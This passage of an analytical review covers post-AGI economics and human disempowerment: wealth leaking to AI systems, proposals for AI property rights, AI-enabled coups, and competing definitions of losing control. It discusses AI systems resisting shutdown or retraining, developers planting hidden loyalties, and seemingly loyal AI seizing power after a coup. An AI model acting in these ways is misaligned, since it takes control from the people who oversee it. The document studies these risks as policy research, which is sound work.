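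Millidge does think it would be larger. He guesses that existing owners receive less than half of the value created in today's economy. But the rest now goes to other people, such as founders and employees, and almost none goes to AI systems, because they cannot own anything. We can therefore infer little from today's turnover among the rich about how fast humanity would lose its share.

The formula also gives the point at which people become poorer in absolute terms. If the economy grows by a factor of G in a round, human wealth grows by G(1 − ℓ), so it falls when

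ℓ > 1 − 1/G

If the economy doubles, people can lose up to half of their share of it without becoming poorer. If it grows by only 3 percent, losing 3 percent of their share makes them slightly poorer. Millidge expects fast growth and therefore predicts relative disempowerment, in which almost everyone might live in great abundance while the human share approaches zero. He thinks this could take decades or centuries, and that people's political power on Earth would outlast their economic power.

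For the share to approach zero, the leak has to continue and nothing can flow back. AI systems might return some wealth by paying taxes, making gifts or buying things from people. Suppose a fraction r of what they hold returns to people each round. The human share then stops falling at

r/(r + ℓ)

With a leak of 1 percent and a return flow of 1 percent, people's share settles at half, but if the leak is 10 percent, it settles at about 9 percent. Both rates could change. AI systems that became rich might use their wealth to lobby for lower taxes, and people who saw their share falling might pass laws to stop it.

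### What economic models leave out

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, published in February 2026, Kulveit extended his criticism of Trammell and Patel to the way economists build models. Economists reduce the world to a few quantities and equations. He argues that their mathematics is usually right, but that they make the important choices earlier, when they decide what to leave out. Advanced AI could undermine assumptions so basic that few economists write them down.

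One assumption in standard models is that only people consume. Firms buy things to make a profit, and the profit goes to people, who spend it on what they want. If AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption too. The economy could then grow very fast while people received little of what it produced.

A reader objected that AI systems would normally buy things to become more productive, which is investment. If they consumed vast amounts for their own sake, the reader would question whether anyone had solved alignment. Another reader summed up much of Kulveit's critique as a warning that AI might be misaligned or that institutions might break down. Kulveit answered that it also matters whom AI is aligned to. In Kulveit's example, a philanthropist creates a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be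 less reliable in keeping to its mission. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests all its income. The AI does exactly what the founder wanted, though the founder may come to regret it, and no living person receives the money or decides how to spend it.

This is a serious problem for the forecast of inequality, because Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to put more of their wealth into trusts that heirs cannot easily spend. The stricter a trust's rules are, the less control any living person has over it. A family trust still pays its heirs, but a foundation like the one in Kulveit's example pays nobody, and its wealth no longer counts as part of the human share even though a person gave it all its instructions.

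Economists also tend to take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has wishes, but her parents can usually change them, often just by explaining what would happen or showing her something new. Because children are easy to influence, the law protects them. Kulveit thinks adults might one day need similar protection from AI. An owner who follows an AI adviser's suggestions may feel in control while the adviser shapes what the owner wants. But good advice also changes people's minds, so we can't tell from the comparison when influence has gone too far.

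The third assumption is that property rights are secure. Kulveit points out that owning something often means that a government or company has a row about it in a database. The row matters because a state is able and willing to enforce it. Many governments have taken property from people who had valid documents. Anyone who assumes that ownership will last is therefore also assuming something about who will control the courts and the police.

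Trammell and Patel hope people could protect their position by remaining able to do damage. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to treat a large, free population as a danger and reduce it.

Kulveit also questions the division between capital and labour, because AI can be copied like a machine but can make decisions like a worker. Slave economies had a similar ambiguity, since slaves were both workers and property. If AI systems owned themselves, statisticians might record their earnings as wages. The labour share of income could then rise towards 100 percent while people earned almost nothing.

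To show how much unstated assumptions matter, Kulveit imagines an analysis with ten of them, each 60 percent likely to be right. The probability that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. If they were either all right or all wrong, the probability would be 60 percent. The assumptions behind the inequality forecast probably aren't independent. If AI stays under human control, for example, courts are more likely to keep working and people are more likely to remain owners.

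Some economic results also hold despite Kulveit's objections. Output can grow rapidly, and human workers can lose most of their share of income, whether people own the machines, the machines own themselves or nobody owns them. The objections mainly affect conclusions about who receives the rest of the income.

### Would AI systems with property respect ours?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies already do. They mainly want to prevent a violent conflict between people and AI.

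Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares only some of its goals has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 from peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

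Trade can change this. If people and AI each gain another 3 from doing business together, peace is worth 6 to each side, more than the 4 either would get by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Salib and Goldstein reject simpler solutions. Threatening AI with punishment adds little if it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe, because people could break it later. A peace treaty has the same weakness, because nobody would be left to sue the AI after a successful attack. They favor ordinary contracts, which are small enough for courts to enforce. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cancer cure. Each deal makes both sides richer and gives them more to lose from a war.

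Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights. It anticipates growth on the scale of another industrial revolution, after which people in 2100 might see us as poor, sick and overworked.

The argument from trade is weaker if people have nothing to sell. In the example above, peace is better than attacking only while each side gains more than 1 from trade. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many think, but Kulveit's reply that AI can be copied counts against this. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of the two acknowledged that trade might eventually stop benefiting both sides.

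In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would have reason to leave ours alone, even if we were no longer useful and lived entirely off our investments. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then worry about being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing. AI systems with property of their own would have the same reason not to seize ours.

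His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and seized grain from peasants between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. There was also a civil war at the time, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse.

### Who would be next?

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, podcast host Daniel Filan doubted that AI systems would see themselves in our position. He suggested that they might take everything from owners who produce nothing and leave productive owners alone. Assadi answered that today's productive AI will one day be obsolete, so if it helps establish that unproductive owners may lose their property, it will eventually lose its own.

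Filan then imagined top AI systems that never become obsolete and do 60 percent of all work, while weaker ones do the other 40 percent. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might respond to an attack on people by refusing to work for the same wages. But Filan pointed out that the top systems could replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves. People who conquer a territory cannot fill it with copies of themselves, so conquest would be more tempting for AI than it is for us.

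AI systems could also agree to respect one another's property and ignore ours. Mowshowitz expects something like this if people don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means, and says it has often happened to groups that were rich but had little power. Assadi replies that "AI against humans" is only one of many ways the world could divide. He fears that denying AI any rights would make this division more likely, because it would give all AI systems the same grievance.

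Assadi's historical examples support both sides. Britain did not confiscate all property when it ruled India, and some royal families kept their lands until 1948, so a much stronger power does not always take everything. But the American government forced the Cherokee off their land even though they had treaties with it and had adopted American farming methods. Assadi argues that this was a mistake because it made later wars with other tribes more costly. Property is therefore safe only if the stronger side benefits from respecting it and knows that it benefits.

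Assadi considers the destruction of Tasmania's native population the hardest case for his view. British settlers arrived suddenly, were far more powerful, and shared no legal system with the people they found. He concludes that his proposal would work best if AI develops slowly and becomes part of the human economy before it can do without us. At the start of 2026 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosive acceleration driven by AI that improves its own software. If that happens, AI systems might never come to depend on our property law.

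### The price of the bargain

The most direct objection to these proposals is that AI systems would end up owning nearly everything. Mowshowitz sees no good solution, because AI systems would find it hard to do business without property, but if they could own it, they would end up with all the capital, even if they never took anything from us. In Millidge's terms, paying AI systems wages opens the leak through which capital passes from people to AI systems.

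When a reader raised this objection in the online discussion, one of the paper's two authors accepted that AI might come to own almost all property. He compared people to South Koreans, who are poorer than Americans but very rich by the standards of their own past, and argued that people with a tiny share of a vast economy could be immensely wealthy. This answers the worry about poverty but not about influence, and it assumes that people can still afford land and energy when they have to compete with AI systems for them.

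Assadi expects companies to limit the leak by building AI that chooses to hand over its wages. Nobody would pay to train AI that kept everything it earned, so companies would have a stronger reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that if a company can make AI willing to give its money away, it can probably make AI do whatever else people want, and property rights then add little protection. Assadi replied that the first AI systems may be easy to align but later ones could drift away from our values, and property would then protect people when alignment no longer did. But those later systems would also be the most likely to keep their wages, so the leak would grow just when people came to rely on the bargain.

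As a compromise, Assadi suggests that a developer could own part of each AI system's earnings, such as a tenth, and the AI would own the rest. A larger share for the developer would slow the flow of wealth from people to AI systems but leave the AI with less to lose from a rebellion.

Giving AI systems property rights might still be worth it if the alternative is dangerous enough. Suppose that without such rights people own everything, but in each round there is a 2 percent chance that AI systems seize it all. After 69 rounds, the chance that people still own anything is 0.98⁶⁹, or about 25 percent. If property rights removed that danger but shifted 1 percent of people's share to AI systems each round, people would be certain to hold about half after 69 rounds. But if the chance of seizure were only 0.1 percent per round, people would have a 93 percent chance of keeping everything without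 granting those rights. Nobody knows either rate, and property rights might reduce the danger without removing it.

Millidge would rather people avoid the choice by preventing AI systems from becoming a population that can copy itself, trade and cover its own costs, and by using only AI that follows human instructions and has no long-term goals of its own. He sees little direct profit in building AI that works for itself, but he thinks it could still arise by mistake, through malice, or because companies keep finding it useful to give their systems a little more autonomy.

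## If a few people control the AI systems, which concern is that?

Suppose a small group controls AI systems that can do nearly all work, including the work of soldiers and officials. The group has far more power than anyone else, which is an extreme form of inequality among people. Nearly everyone else has lost their leverage, and the worry about disempowerment is based on that same loss. This resembles case B in the example of the 1,000 units, where one person holds almost everything and the human share is 100 percent.

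A ruler could pay everyone the same generous income and still make every decision alone, so income figures might not show this concentration of power. *Human empowerment in an AI society* contrasts the concentration of power among a few people with a system in which every actor loses influence at once, though nobody wanted that result. Most people would be powerless in both cases, but only in the first would anyone gain power.

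### Why seizing power has taken many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), co-written by Tom Davidson, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has historically limited what rulers could do. Established democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

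This check can be strong even when each person is likely to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If machines replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59 percent, and if machines replace all 20, the check is gone. Real officers watch one another, so they might all refuse or all give in, but the plotters still have to persuade them.

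AI systems would not automatically obey one person. Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies and governments. But leaders have reasons to want systems that are loyal to them personally. Leaders also have legitimate authority to give orders, which makes it hard to specify exactly when a system should refuse one. A war or other emergency could leave little time to settle this. Developers might also give systems hidden loyalties, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

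Once in power, a ruler with such systems could ignore strikes and replace even the allies who had helped the ruler take power. Such a ruler would not need the inner circle that most dictators have to share power with, so control could pass from a few people to one. The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most versions also assume that armies and governments let AI work without human staff. Forethought thinks early countermeasures could make the risk very low.

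A coup of this kind could begin whether or not the AI was aligned. If the AI only appeared loyal, the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that human plotters would make such a takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to check it. Case B could therefore turn into case C or D, and the plotters might not notice until it was too late.

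### A few owners and everyone else

A small group could also become dominant without a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that the debate about whether people can control AI has overshadowed the older question of who controls the people in control. He explores an extreme outcome that he considers possible but does not predict.

In his scenario, governments compete with one another and badly need growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, give them money, and protect them from spies. This backing lets the companies raise money more cheaply and buy up their suppliers and customers. Firms that stay independent become trapped. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $4 million. If rebuilding the old workforce would add $3 million a year to the original $10 million, the AI supplier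 can later raise its price to almost $13 million a year.

Competition between suppliers would prevent this if there were enough of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for connecting businesses' software to language models.

Carvalho then considers a family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to sell cars to pay for its food, cooks and gardeners. If it converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house, it no longer needs customers. The state then has no sales or wages to tax, and measured output may shrink even as the family lives better. Medieval lords depended on the stewards, blacksmiths and butchers who kept their estates going, but Carvalho fears that owners who needed nobody might let everyone else die, or do something worse.

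Complete self-sufficiency seems unlikely, however. Carvalho reports that one company in Taiwan makes 92 percent of the world's advanced processors, and that only one company, in the Netherlands, builds the equipment to print them. A family with its own robots would still need to buy chips. He also mentions a club of owners who trade only with one another, which is more plausible and would have much the same effect on everyone outside the club.

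### When does AI's gain become people's loss?

Bales shows that AI systems can gain power without people losing it, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the capacity to do many things, which money and technology provide. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power-over, called domination, always has a victim, but other power-over can be harmless, as when a basketball team agrees to let a coach direct its training.

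The usual argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal. AI systems gaining power-to isn't enough to make people lose out, but Bales describes two ways it could lead to that. AI systems might use their abilities to gain power over people, either to exploit their work or to stop them from interfering. Or they might take resources that people need, without caring about people.

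The first route requires an AI strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that we can assume it exists. The AI must also gain more from force than from trade, although war is damaging and risky even for the winner. The second route requires neither condition, but to leave people destitute, the AI would probably need goals so broad that more resources would always help it achieve them. Bales considers the evidence for such strong assumptions speculative and is sceptical of an AI takeover.

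If a human ruler controls the AI, the argument needs fewer assumptions about machines, because the ruler supplies the goals and the AI does not need its own. The ruler's power over others is also illegitimate from the start. But the argument still depends on someone wanting this much power and nobody being able to stop them.

Bales's two routes also apply to rulers. A dictator whose machines do all the work and can defeat any revolt has little reason to order people about, and might ignore them, like the owners in Carvalho's scenario. But ignored people are safe only if the ruler's machines do not need the land and energy those people depend on.

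### Can humanity hold power?

Saying that humanity has lost power seems to treat eight billion people as a single holder of power. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. Their examples, according to Pauer-Studer (2014), include companies, governments, trade unions, churches and universities. In their view, an agent is anything with a way to act on its beliefs and aims. A company has accounts that describe its situation, targets that state its aims, and managers who act on both. List adds in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency still has its foundations in individuals.

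Humanity does not meet this standard. Chin and colleagues observe that it has no central authority and no explicit objectives. It also has no designed procedure for making decisions. Nations are harder to classify. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) lists nations and peoples among the disputed examples of groups that can act morally as a group.

But a group can have abilities without being an agent, as the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues. Six strangers with no leader may be able to push a stranded car off the road, though none of them could do it alone. Humanity has used an ability of this kind. When scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. If people could no longer do such things together, humanity would have lost a real ability, even though it was never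 an agent.

Collins also argues that groups as large and unorganised as humanity cannot have obligations. If that is right, only individual people and organised groups, such as states and companies, can have a duty to keep control of AI.

### Three definitions of human disempowerment

Under a strict definition, humanity is disempowered only when no human has influence over where civilisation goes, a condition Bales calls "disenfranchisement". The definition doesn't specify how much influence counts. Bales imagines people keeping Earth and flourishing there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have no say in most of what happened, but Bales hesitates to call it disempowered.

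Under a majority definition, humanity is disempowered when most humans have no influence. Heitzig and Potham built their measure of human power on a similar idea. They require that adding one all-powerful person to a population leaves the total measured power unchanged. They prove that if one person loses their last choice between two options, giving unlimited power to 2^ξ − 1 others who had the same choice (seven people when the parameter ξ is 3) cannot make up for it.

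The majority definition has to include what people achieve through parties, unions and majorities. If it counted only decisive votes, almost nobody would have influence, even in a healthy democracy. Suppose 1,000,001 people vote in a referendum and each is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that one particular vote decides the result is about √(2/πn), where n is the number of other voters, or roughly 1 in 1,250.

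Under a collective definition, humanity is disempowered when people can't decide anything important together. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as its ability to set and reset the goals that determine its future. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) similarly holds that humanity should be able to choose its own future. It describes humanity's will as the range of futures that people want enough to act on, a description that allows for disagreement.

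Humanity has seldom decided anything together. In 1400, people in Europe and the Americas did not know of each other, so by this definition humanity was disempowered long before AI. Some writers whom Chin and colleagues cite conclude that humanity can't lose control because it never had it. The definition is more useful for comparing what people can do together now with what they could do before.

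### A dictator, an adviser and a country without AI

The table applies the definitions to humanity as a whole. For simplicity, the democracy includes everyone in the world.

| Case | No human has influence | Most humans have none | Humans cannot decide together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world dictator with obedient AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| A democracy that follows AI advice but can reject it | No | No | No |
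| A democracy that can no longer reject the advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A country without advanced AI | No | Only if most people live in such countries | Not necessarily |

Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. If the AI kept carrying out a dictator's plans after the dictator died, no living person would decide anything. Bales remarks that if machines carried out a human plan after people had died out, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. Anyone who uses the strict definition must decide whether the wishes of the dead count. If they don't, case B could become case C even though the AI obeyed the dictator perfectly.

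Whether voters in the democracy are disempowered depends largely on what it means to be able to reject advice. Sharma and colleagues do not count deferring to AI as disempowerment unless it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a stricter test based on what a person could still guarantee whatever the adviser said. If voters follow the AI's advice unchecked on 30 percent of decisions, they can guarantee their own choice on only the other 70 percent, even if the advice has always been excellent.

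Reliance can also grow with use. Oberman models it with the formula

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where ε is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, η is how much each round of advice adds to reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If people start with no reliance, η is 0.05 and reliance never fades, they follow the AI on more than half of decisions after 14 rounds. If δ is also 0.05, reliance never rises above half.

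The model describes one person and leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as a parliament does when it questions its experts. The model may therefore overstate the danger to a country with vigorous public debate. But even a parliament that understands the advice may be unable to reject it, like the directors of the furniture maker in the earlier example. A dictator who relied on AI advice could also become unable to reject it, and so become a figurehead.

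A country without advanced AI could lose power while people elsewhere gained it. Carvalho expects the United States and China to lead. American companies could withdraw AI labour from a country, as in a strike, without anyone there having voted for it. Other democracies would also depend on the United States for defence against AI-designed weapons. Developing countries might have little to bargain with besides rare minerals, and they could no longer count on catching up economically.

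Such a country would also struggle to tax the companies it depended on. Suppose a local subsidiary earns $100 million but pays $90 million in software fees to a sister company in a tax haven. At a 25 percent tax rate, the government collects $2.5 million instead of $25 million, just when it is losing income tax from workers whom AI has replaced.

Humanity is not disempowered in the strict sense, because people in other countries still make decisions. Whether most humans have lost their influence depends on how many countries are in this position. The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. Humans might still decide things together through treaties, but the countries with AI could write them without the other countries.

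If only one small country falls behind, none of the three definitions covers the loss, because they all concern humanity as a whole. The idea of group agency helps describe it, because a state is an agent that can lose power to other states even if its citizens remain equal and humanity loses nothing. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on specifying who has control and at what level. The problem would be smaller if advanced AI became cheap enough for every country to run its own. Carvalho thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, inexpensive model in January 2025, though he warned that governments might restrict such models for security reasons.

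This case could also lead to the first one. Forethought warns that rapid progress might let one country dominate all the others, and whoever seized power there could then rule the world.

### Which definition is useful for what?

The strict definition suits research on whether AI systems, or institutions that nobody directs, have escaped human control, because as long as any human still decides, that person could change course. But someone who used only this definition would have to say that humanity controls its future even under a worldwide tyranny.

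The majority definition is better for questions about rights and constitutions because it is based on whether ordinary people can protect themselves. But it does not distinguish a human ruler from a machine, so it does little to identify who needs to be stopped. The collective definition is the most useful for arms races and business competition. In the earlier example of 100 firms, each owner can still decide whether to delegate to AI, but the owners together cannot prevent an outcome that harms them all.

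These choices all involve value judgments. Sienicki and Sienicki note that judging whether a loss of influence threatens humanity's future requires deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

Even with a generous basic income, people would have no way to remove the few who rule them, and they would remain at risk if the rulers' AI turned out to be disloyal. Someone who treats rule by a few only as inequality may overlook this and conclude that the income solves the problem.

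Someone who treats control of AI systems by a few people only as human disempowerment may overlook that particular people planned it and benefit from it. Those people, such as a general or a chief executive, can have obligations, though humanity as a whole may be unable to. Engineers might also look for a fault in the AI and find none, because a dictator's obedient AI army would pass a test of whether an AI system does what its operator wants.

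## How does public debate confuse the two concerns?

The best-documented example of the confusion is the reception of Rudolf Laine's December 2024 essay, which argued that labour-replacing AI would take away people's leverage. In January 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, and in the subtitle he described Laine's text as "a recent essay on wealth inequality".

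In Alexander's summary, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and the gaps between them will last forever. He also reports Laine's point that states would have less reason to treat people well once AI could replace their workers, but he concludes from it only that the future might have less redistribution.

A reader concerned only with inequality may accept futures that someone worried about leverage would reject. Alexander imagines billionaires who each declare themselves the immortal god-king of a colony planet and compete for subjects by offering good living conditions. He lists this among mostly benign outcomes, partly because the average subject would live among neighbours of equal wealth. But the subjects would have no say in how their king ruled. Being able to leave for another planet would give them some leverage,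 but only while the kings wanted subjects.

In another of Alexander's scenarios, a few thousand rich people fill the galaxy with their descendants, and everyone still on Earth becomes a negligible share of the population. He expects wealth inequality in that world to be very low, but says we might regret that the old population had lost control of the future.

He gave some attention to power, suggesting that people worried about inequality could work to keep the government democratic. The White House could, for example, ask AI companies to make their models obey the government over the company when the two conflict.

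Laine later added a note to the essay saying that many readers had taken "capital" to mean only money, or had thought the main concern was "human-human inequality". In a review about a year after publication, Laine wrote that people had discussed whether to save money before AI arrives, how unequal people would become, and how bad that would be, rather than power and ambition. One commenter calculated that a person with $1 million holds two billionths of the world's wealth, and wondered how much good that share could do later. Laine thought many of these points were sound but not relevant to the essay's argument.

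Some of this confusion came from the essay itself. It opened by disputing the claim that money will not matter once AI can do all work, an opening Laine later called "probably a confusing and misleading move". It also warned of a static society with a fixed ruling caste, which is a worry about inequality as well as influence. In the review, Laine suggested that "AGI entrenches capital and reduces dynamism in society" might have been a better title, but that title also mentions capital first.

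### The permanent underclass

Meanwhile, the idea of a permanent underclass had become a joke that many people took seriously. In the New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) explains that Americans began using "underclass" in the 1960s for factory workers whom automation had left behind. In the new version, people have a few years to build wealth before AI replaces all labour, and after that everyone stays in whatever class they have reached.

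A satirical account on X told its followers they had two years to start a podcast if they wanted to escape the underclass. In a New Yorker column about the joke, Kyle Chayka described the fear behind such posts as one of "a new norm of inequality".

In January 2026 Alexander criticised the meme in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He traced it to Laine's essay, a post on the blog Philosophy Bear, and Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He thinks AI will probably either kill everyone or make everyone immensely rich. He considers it much less likely that a few oligarchs will take the gains, and he expects other people to be fine even then. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and concludes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

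A person who owned a moon would not be poor, but would still depend on the generosity of people who needed nothing in return. A reader of both writers objected that generosity towards distant strangers depends on culture, which AI could change a great deal.

Alexander's essay also comes close to accepting Laine's argument. He reasons that if the next few years are the last chance to become rich, they are also the last chance to change the world, since anyone who could still change it could find someone to pay for that. He treats this as a reason to do something worthwhile now, and Laine agreed with the advice. But his reasoning implies that most people in those futures would later have no influence on the world beyond their own lives.

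Other writers have given the meme a different meaning. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, from June 2026, argues that neither property nor shares in AI companies would save anyone "made of flesh and blood", including billionaires. Chayka's underclass is most people, as in case B of the 1,000-unit example, where one person holds nearly everything, while Borretti's is all of humanity, as in case C.

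### Why the two are easy to confuse

Both concerns begin with a fall in the value of human labour, so writers often report their effects together. Sun, for example, expects mass automation to cause "a decline in worker bargaining power and the labor share of income". These usually fall together, but one can be high while the other is low. Suppose an automated port earns $500 million a year and employs 50 people at $200,000 each. The workers receive only 2 percent of the revenue, but if nobody can replace them, they can close the port by striking. Now suppose a government spends half of national income on wages for work that nobody needs. Workers receive a large share of income, but a strike would do the government no harm.

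The word "capital" adds to the confusion. Laine used it in the broad sense that includes machines and software. A reader who thinks only of money will conclude that the solution is to save more, or to join an AI company and collect its shares. That may help one person get ahead of others, but it would not make governments and companies need people again.

Words such as "everyone" can change meaning partway through an argument. *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening idea is going round Silicon Valley"; 格隆, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Sun's essay, asks whether AI might make all people equally useless, including the elite. That question is about humanity, but most of the commentary's evidence is about elites who lost out to other people. It cites the British aristocracy, whose sons died at a higher rate than ordinary soldiers in the First World War, and the homework-help company Chegg, which lost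 more than 99.5 percent of its peak value. It concludes that power will eventually pass to new owners, which is a different prediction from everyone becoming useless.

"Underclass" has the same problem. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* starts from an older American meaning, poor people who live on welfare although they could work. "Permanent" adds the question of whether people can rise, which is the main subject of Milanović and Gilman's *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026). Mobility is different from inequality, since people may often change rank in a very unequal society and never do so in a fairly equal one. A society's inequality and mobility don't show whether humans or machines make its important decisions.

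Averages can also mislead. Sun quotes Molly Kinder, who studies work at the Brookings Institution, as saying that globalisation grew the US economy and lowered prices, "but there were clear losers". Breaking down the average shows who lost money but not who makes the decisions, so Alexander's galaxy of plutocrats' descendants could look good on both average income and the Gini coefficient.

Most versions of the meme also tacitly assume that people will own the machines. In the version Sun describes, the rich use superintelligent machines "to do their bidding". The rich would resemble what Millidge calls an aristocracy living off a population of AI workers. The essay *against the permanent underclass* accepts that returns on capital may soar and that a large, unhappy underclass may form for a time. But it asks how the owners could make their position permanent, and complains that many people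 "cling to the idea that money will somehow save them". If the owners cannot keep control, the meme describes a temporary stage on the way to the disempowerment of humanity.

### Answering the wrong worry

People who confuse the concerns often respond to a fear of losing influence by promising income. Amodei told the news site Axios in 2025 that democracy depends on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value". He has since written that Anthropic may be able to keep paying its employees long after they stop creating economic value. The payments would protect their income but would not restore the leverage he had described.

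Academic work has the same gap. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites Kulveit and colleagues' argument that replacing workers could weaken people's control over society. Its main economic remedies are help for displaced workers and royalties from AI companies to people whose writing or art they use for training. Royalties would give these writers and artists money, but no new way to influence a company that already has their work. Hazra and colleagues also want more people to take part in making AI policy, which does address influence.

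Some replies address only inequality. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人*, relays a Business Insider report on Anish Acharya, a partner at the investment firm a16z. Acharya called the permanent underclass an absurd and gloomy fantasy. He argued that AI has spread opportunity more widely than earlier technology booms did, with about 20 influential companies at each level of the industry. This reasonably answers the fear that two companies will take everything, but if AI replaced nearly all labour, 20 companies might need workers no more than two would. His other point, that hospitals still want radiologists, does bear on leverage, but only while it remains true.

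The opposite mistake is to dismiss inequality because something worse might happen. Alexander's first reason for doubting Laine's forecast was that AI might kill everyone, which he suggested was a deeper problem than inequality. The forecast would be wrong if everyone died, but inequality would still matter in the futures where people survive, and Alexander went on to discuss how to prevent it. Others reverse the argument and call extinction a distraction from job losses. In both cases, people rank the two problems when they could work on both.

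The following statements from 2026, all of which Sun reports, show how a remedy can match or miss the concern behind it.

| Statement | Concern | What the remedy would change |
|---|---|---|
| A white paper by OpenAI addresses the concentration of wealth and power in firms like itself | Inequality, including unequal power | Mainly income and ownership, through higher taxes on capital and a public fund that holds stakes in AI companies |
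| Amodei warns that AI could create an "underclass" with no jobs or very low wages | Inequality | Income, if companies pay employees they no longer need |
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants many more teachers and nurses on much higher pay | Job losses | Income, and some leverage |
| A campaign ad tested for Democrats tells voters that the other side works "for the bots" | Loss of influence | Income, by making companies and billionaires "pay their fair share" |

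The ad has the clearest mismatch. Its slogan suggests that politicians answer to machines, but it promises to tax people and companies. Clark's proposal comes closest to addressing both concerns, because teachers and nurses could still go on strike, but he expects the money for their wages to come from selling AI, so they would depend on whoever controlled that revenue. OpenAI's public fund would give citizens influence as well as dividends if they could use its shares to vote on what AI companies do. Sun found the paper vague about how its proposals would work.

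Sun's own essay could be a fifth entry. Sun opens with the fear that ordinary people will "lose their economic leverage" and ends by calling mainly for a safety net and a plan to help workers through the transition. But Sun also recognises that Clark's approach protects leverage in a way that cash payments would not.

One statement in the essay is really about the leverage people still have. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said on a March 2026 panel with the president of the Teamsters union that he would warn his peers that the country "could blow up politically" and that none of them would make money if it did. His warning refers to the power to do damage that Trammell and Patel describe. That power gives business leaders a selfish reason to care about workers, but it also explains why some of them might be satisfied with payments just large enough to prevent unrest.

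### What surveys ask

Polls show clearly that Americans are worried about AI, but much less clearly which concern worries them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls from 2026, all based on random samples, and all five found more negative than positive views. In June, for example, 52 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 percent said the reverse.

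The wording of a poll affects its results. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it, including 37 percent in that Pew poll. Trends also vary with the question. In Pew's surveys, the "more concerned" group grew from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. But in a Bentley University and Gallup poll, nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup reports that young adults became more sceptical on several measures, including AI's effect on jobs.

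Some poll questions are about economic harm. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively poll finds*, nearly eight in ten people in the Bentley-Gallup poll expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6 percent expected it to increase them. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 72 percent of voters worried about AI lowering wages "for people like you". These answers don't separate the two concerns, because someone who loses a job can lose both income and leverage.

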